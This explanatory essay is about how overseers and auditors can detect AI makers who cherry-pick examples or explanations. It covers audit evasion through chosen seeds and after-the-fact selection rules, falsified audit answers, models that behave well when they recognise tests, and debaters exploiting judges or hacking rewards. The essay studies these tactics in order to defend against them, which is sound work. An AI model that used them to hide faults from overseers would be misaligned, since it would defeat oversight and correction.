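An overseer usually can't tell from the examples alone whether someone meant to mislead. If the robot's maker had drawn two of the fifteen maps at random, the draw would have had a 74% chance of missing both revealing ones. A maker who sincerely believes the penalty is 7 might also pick *d* = 2 and *d* = 8 to show a clear case of each behaviour. Even a careful selection method can mislead by accident, as one did in the 2017 driving study when people saw only one of two strategies.

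Two maps chosen at random would have exposed the robot about one time in four, and more maps would have raised the odds, but a maker who chooses the maps deliberately can show any number without exposing it. Telling a dishonest maker which maps are missing can also help them prepare a more misleading selection, whereas an honest maker will welcome the information.

Tools for catching deliberate deception may not work on accidental deception. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, it had almost perfectly flagged bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it on a cue. On the misleading programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a model with no plan to deceive has no trace of one for the probe to detect. However, their model's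 unusual training makes it hard to generalise from this result.

### Isn't every useful explanation selective?

A useful explanation always leaves things out. Showing only the two maps that properly teach the robot's objective, *d* = 2 and *d* = 4, also omits thirteen others. Ransom points out that, in general, efficient communication leaves gaps between the message and its meaning, which listeners fill by reasoning about why the speaker chose those words. An overseer who insisted on seeing everything would have to go back to watching the robot on every route.

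Omission matters only if the missing examples would surprise someone who had seen the rest, so the reply is right that it is no fault in itself. An exact learner who has seen *d* = 2 and *d* = 4 predicts all thirteen missing routes correctly, but the owner, after seeing *d* = 2 and *d* = 8, probably gets two wrong. Those errors may not matter for every purpose. An owner who would tolerate a loss of 3 points on any map does not need to know about them.

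This standard is hard for outsiders to apply, because they would need to know the missing examples to say whether those would have been surprising. Hinns and colleagues instead propose a procedural standard, which counts an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the best available by the provider's own rule for ranking explanations. By this standard, a lender that always reports the explanation with the fewest changes is selective but not dishonest.

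Whoever gives an explanation can mislead by choosing the rule that selects it. In one example, a woman would have got a loan if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man, or if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older. The first explanation involves fewer changes, but the second is slightly closer to her actual situation by a common measure of distance. A lender that looks at both before announcing its rule can say that it always reports the closest one, which hides its dependence on gender.

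## How can an overseer guard against selected examples?

An overseer can guard against selected examples by not letting the AI's maker choose the examples, or by testing what they have learned on examples that nobody chose. Both work better than trying to detect selection afterwards.

### Detecting selection afterwards

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's own ranking rule would put another one first. They also studied whether an outside auditor can detect cherry-picking. The woman in their loan example saw nothing wrong with her explanation because she never saw the one that involved gender.

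An auditor can apply this definition only by knowing the alternatives. The paper considers three levels of access:

- With full access, the auditor has the code, the settings, the ranking rule and the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), and can rerun everything.
- With partial access, the auditor lacks something, such as the seeds or the model itself.
- With the explanations alone, detection is almost always infeasible. One exception is a provider who claims to use a simple model but gives explanations that imply a more complicated one. If a high income helped men and hurt women, for instance, a linear model could not be responsible.

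Even an auditor with full access may miss selected explanations. In one test, a provider generated ten explanations per person and secretly avoided reporting those that involved sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest alternative, an auditor who reran the code could see that some reported explanations were not the closest. When the provider claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes, the first ten cases all looked right, because several explanations often had equally few changes. Eight of the first 100 cases revealed the selection. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of finding nothing wrong, and needs to check 36 to bring that chance below 5%.

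Scores for explanation quality don't help much either. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 runs that could use every feature with 100 that could not use the sensitive ones, pairing them by seed. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so the explanations that hid something scored better. An auditor can confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanations, but cannot rule out that the provider tried other procedures first and didn't disclose them.

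### A rule fixed in advance

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting providers' choices. Providers would declare their seeds and settings in advance, or average over several seeds, and regulators would agree on standard procedures for each field.

A rule for choosing examples gives little protection if the maker proposes it after seeing the results. Suppose the delivery robot's maker offers to show the maps with the shortest and longest detours. These are *d* = 2 and *d* = 30, and the robot's routes are right on both. Showing the two shortest detours would have sounded just as neutral, but it would have included *d* = 4, where the robot's route is wrong.

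Declared seeds have the same weakness. If a fault appears with nine seeds in ten, a provider who privately tries twenty seeds before declaring one has an 88% chance of finding one that hides the fault. The overseer, or a regulator, should therefore pick the rule and the seeds after the provider can no longer change the system.

A fixed rule for choosing examples may suit most systems in a field but miss what is unusual about one of them. If the rule is public, a developer also knows exactly which behaviour to clean up.

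### Random samples

Drawing examples at random from everything the AI does removes the maker's choice without requiring anyone to guess where the faults are. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of cases, then *n* random cases all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the overseer needs:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For rare behaviours, this is roughly 3/*p*.

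| How often the behaviour occurs | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cases for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

An owner drawing at random would need 12 of the 15 muddy maps to have a 95% chance of including one that reveals the wrong penalty, but an owner who knew which map to check would need only that one.

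Reading 299 transcripts at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours. If the reader recognises the behaviour only half the time, they need to read twice as many. A clean sample can also miss misbehaviour. An AI that misbehaves once in 200 cases would still produce 299 clean transcripts 22% of the time, and if it handled a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 5,000 times a day.

The cases should come from real use, because a language model may recognise staged tests. The maker usually holds the records of that use, so the overseer needs some assurance that they are complete, and someone other than the maker has to draw the cases.

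An auditor can also mix random sampling with a targeted search. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a program that uses earlier cases to learn where an AI tends to fail, then chooses the next cases accordingly. The statistics account for the influence of earlier results on that choice. Before a system has real users, however, the auditor has to invent the cases, so a group of failures may be much rarer in real use than in the audit.

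### Situations chosen by the overseer

An overseer who picks the situations can focus on those where a wrong objective would change what the system does. The maker might still change the system after the audit. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its conclusion would hold for every system the maker could switch to without contradicting the answers already given.

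Choosing examples at random does not guarantee that they will stay representative. Yan and Zhang consider an auditor who wants to know how often a lender approves people in some group. In a version with 200 applicants, the auditor checks 100 at random, finds 50 approvals and correctly estimates a rate of 50%. The lender could then refuse all the applicants the auditor did not check, which would lower the true rate to 25%, or approve them all, which would raise it to 75%. Either way, the auditor would get the same answers by checking the same 100 applicants again.

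Yan and Zhang's solution is to use what the auditor knows about the kind of model the company has. Let *V* be the set of models that fit the answers so far. The auditor can stop when all the models in *V* give nearly the same result for the property under audit. Until then, the number of questions still needed in the worst case is:

Cost(*V*) = 1 + min over questions *x* of max over answers *y* of Cost(*V* after *x* gets answer *y*)

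Asking the question that achieves this minimum is the best fixed strategy, but the calculation is impractical. Yan and Zhang also give a practical approximation, based on a machine teaching algorithm that looks for a small set of examples sufficient to determine the property, so the auditor doesn't have to learn the whole model.

The approach works well for the delivery robot if it must be one of the sixteen that detour up to some length. After the owner has seen it detour at *d* = 6 and cross at *d* = 8, the maker cannot change its behaviour without changing one of those routes. But if the robot could follow any pattern, the maker could change its route on all thirteen other maps.

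In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if a company's model can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions protects better than random sampling. In experiments with common models, they found that more flexible models are harder to audit robustly. This is discouraging for auditors of large neural networks, and the researchers argue that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions.

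*Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that larger audits and stricter limits reduce but do not eliminate a company's scope for changing its model afterwards. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), the model's owner tells the auditor about planned changes, and the auditor works out which of them would preserve the audited property. The simpler alternative is to audit again with new questions after every update.

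### Hiding which questions count

A company may also give false answers during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to that report, Meta tracked which search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

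A few false answers can be enough to hide a fault. If an audit covers 200 people from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit, changing two answers is enough to pass.

The auditor can include some check questions to which they already know the true answer, perhaps because they asked through the company's ordinary public service. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers and cannot recognise the *k* check questions, the chance of catching it is:

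1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ

If a company has changed two of its 400 answers, an auditor who checks 20 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding a changed one, compared with 88% if the company has changed 40. Under the method in the 2026 paper, the company has to answer a much larger set of questions, and the auditor retrieves only some of the answers, using a cryptographic technique that hides from the company which ones. Because the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will see, it has to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing.

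This makes more work for the company but hardly any for the auditor. But it assumes that someone falsifies the answers of an otherwise unchanged model. Hiding which questions count achieves nothing if the language model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and the whole set of questions looks like one.

### Treating silence as bad news

Economists have a classic argument, often called unravelling, that selective disclosure should fail. It comes from separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose five makers sell robots that take 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 wrong routes, and each maker can either prove its number or stay silent. If they all stay silent, a buyer expects two wrong routes, so the makers with 0 and 1 gain by disclosing. The buyer then expects three from the rest, so the maker with 2 discloses too. That raises the expectation to 3.5, so the maker with 3 also discloses.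 Only the maker with 4 has no reason to disclose, and the buyer can infer its number from its silence.

In the muddy maps example, the argument implies that the owner should assume the worst that fits the evidence. If the maker shows only *d* = 2 and *d* = 8, the longest detour the robot will take could be 2, 4 or 6 steps. The sceptical owner assumes 2, which is correct. If the robot did detour at 6, the maker could show that map to answer the suspicion.

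People are less sceptical than the argument requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this argument with a simple game in which one player had private information and could reveal or withhold it. Those players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on what they thought the other player would do, and on average they were right. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they weren't told. Overseers rarely get such feedback, because nobody routinely tells them afterwards what a maker left out.

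An organisation could adopt a rule that any requested example the maker doesn't provide counts as a failure, so that it doesn't have to rely on each person's scepticism. But it is hard to know what to request. The owner of the robot has a list of fifteen maps, but nobody has a list of all the situations a language model might face, and assuming the worst about every missing one would mean rejecting every model. Scepticism also penalises honest makers who lack the evidence, perhaps because they could not afford the tests.

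### Someone with a reason to find what is missing

An overseer who doesn't know which examples are missing may be able to rely on an opponent to point them out. A company could pay a rival or an outside auditor for each revealing example it finds. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed an AI version, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. If one side showed the robot's owner the maps with *d* = 2 and *d* = 8, the other could win by showing the map with *d* = 4. The owner would only have to see that the route on that map is wrong, without having thought of the map beforehand.

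*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people, who judged claims about little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half of them started with a false belief about the subject. When people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one of the claims, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that chance could explain the difference between the two final scores. Combining several people's verdicts by a weighted vote gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%.

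AI judges gained less from debate. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. An overseer who delegates judging to a weaker AI might therefore lose much of the benefit.

Debate may suit the problem of missing examples better than these averages suggest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see. Debate could beat a single adviser in those experiments because the debaters quoted the relevant parts, and its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. That is disappointing for judging difficult reasoning, but an overseer whose main worry is omitted evidence needs a method that reveals it.

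Judges can still decide for the wrong reasons. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. In most debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim that it kept returning to. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Still, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the assumption that human judgments reliably reward correct answers, and this result challenges it.

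Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a formal debate in which one side slightly biases each of its reports. The bias can be too small to affect who wins, but the information it conveys about some other matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having the opponent check for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which narrows this freedom but gives the judge more work. An overseer who wants to know an AI's objective should therefore make the objective the subject of the debate, because in a debate about something else, correcting a misleading impression of the objective doesn't help the opponent win.

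Training may make debaters more useful. Carro and colleagues say that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. But they also describe work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning while the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

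### Checking a teacher nobody trusts

Computer scientists have studied how someone with little computing power or data can check the claims of a more powerful party they do not trust. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a prover who offers a rule for predicting something and a verifier with limited data who decides whether to accept it. The verifier should nearly always accept an honest prover's rule and should rarely accept a bad rule from a dishonest prover, however clever.

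Checking a proposed rule takes relatively few cases if some rule in the class predicts perfectly. The verifier tries the proposed rule on random cases and counts the errors. Telling a good rule from one that is wrong in a share ε of cases takes on the order of 1/ε² cases, no matter how complicated the class is. Learning a rule from random cases takes at least on the order of *d*/ε cases, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class and can be arbitrarily large.

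Selected examples are harder to guard against if no rule is perfect. Suppose a teacher says that the robot takes only detours of 2 steps, and the overseer finds this wrong on 10% of days. The robot may be erratic, or the teacher may be withholding a better rule. The teacher can largely settle this by pointing to two groups of errors. On 5% of days the robot crossed the mud at *d* = 2, and on another 5% it detoured at *d* = 4 or more. Any mud penalty that predicts a crossing at *d* = 2 also predicts one on every longer map, so it gets the whole second group wrong. Every other penalty gets the whole first group wrong. No penalty can therefore be wrong on fewer than 5% of days, and the teacher's rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best one. The overseer can check both figures on a random sample of days. However, the proof covers only rules about mud, and a radio signal unknown to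 the overseer might explain all the errors.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to rules made of *d* such switching points, which the verifier can check with roughly √*d* random cases, while learning them takes on the order of *d*. In another of their protocols, the verifier asks the prover to look up answers the verifier cannot get itself, and mixes in some it already knows as a check. But they also construct a class of rules for which checking takes about as many cases as learning, so a teacher's help does not always reduce the number of cases needed.

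Later, *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gave protocols in which the verifier needs far fewer queries or samples than the prover, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) applied the approach to neural networks. None of this work uses human verifiers who must understand what they accept.

### Teaching with chosen examples, checking with random ones

These results suggest a division of labour. Chosen examples are an efficient way to learn what an AI is optimizing, even from a teacher with something to hide, as long as the overseer then tests the lesson on cases the teacher did not choose:

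1. The maker fixes the version of the AI that the overseer will judge.
2. The teacher shows its examples, and the overseer writes down a rule for what the AI will do.
3. Someone the teacher does not control draws random cases from real use.
4. The overseer predicts each case before seeing what the AI did.

Suppose the teacher shows the robot's owner only *d* = 2 and *d* = 8, so the owner expects the robot to take the intended routes. Drawing *d* = 4 or *d* = 6 at random would show that the owner's rule is wrong. With one random map a day, the chance that the owner still hasn't discovered the mistake after 21 days is just under 5%.

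The owner could have learned the robot's behaviour from random maps in about the same time, so the lesson saves little time here. It saves much more when the objective is complicated, because the number of checks depends only on the error rate the overseer will tolerate. 299 correct predictions in a row would rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, whether the rule has two weights or two hundred.

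Wrong predictions do not prove that the teacher was dishonest, because people misread good examples too. If the overseer writes the rule they inferred precisely enough for a program to make the predictions, they can tell whether an error came from the rule or from a slip in applying it.

Random cases will mostly be ordinary, so the overseer should add some cases of their own where a mistake would be serious, and count those separately. The overseer can also learn from each wrong prediction. But once they revise the rule to fit it, the old sample is no longer an independent check, and the next round needs a new one.
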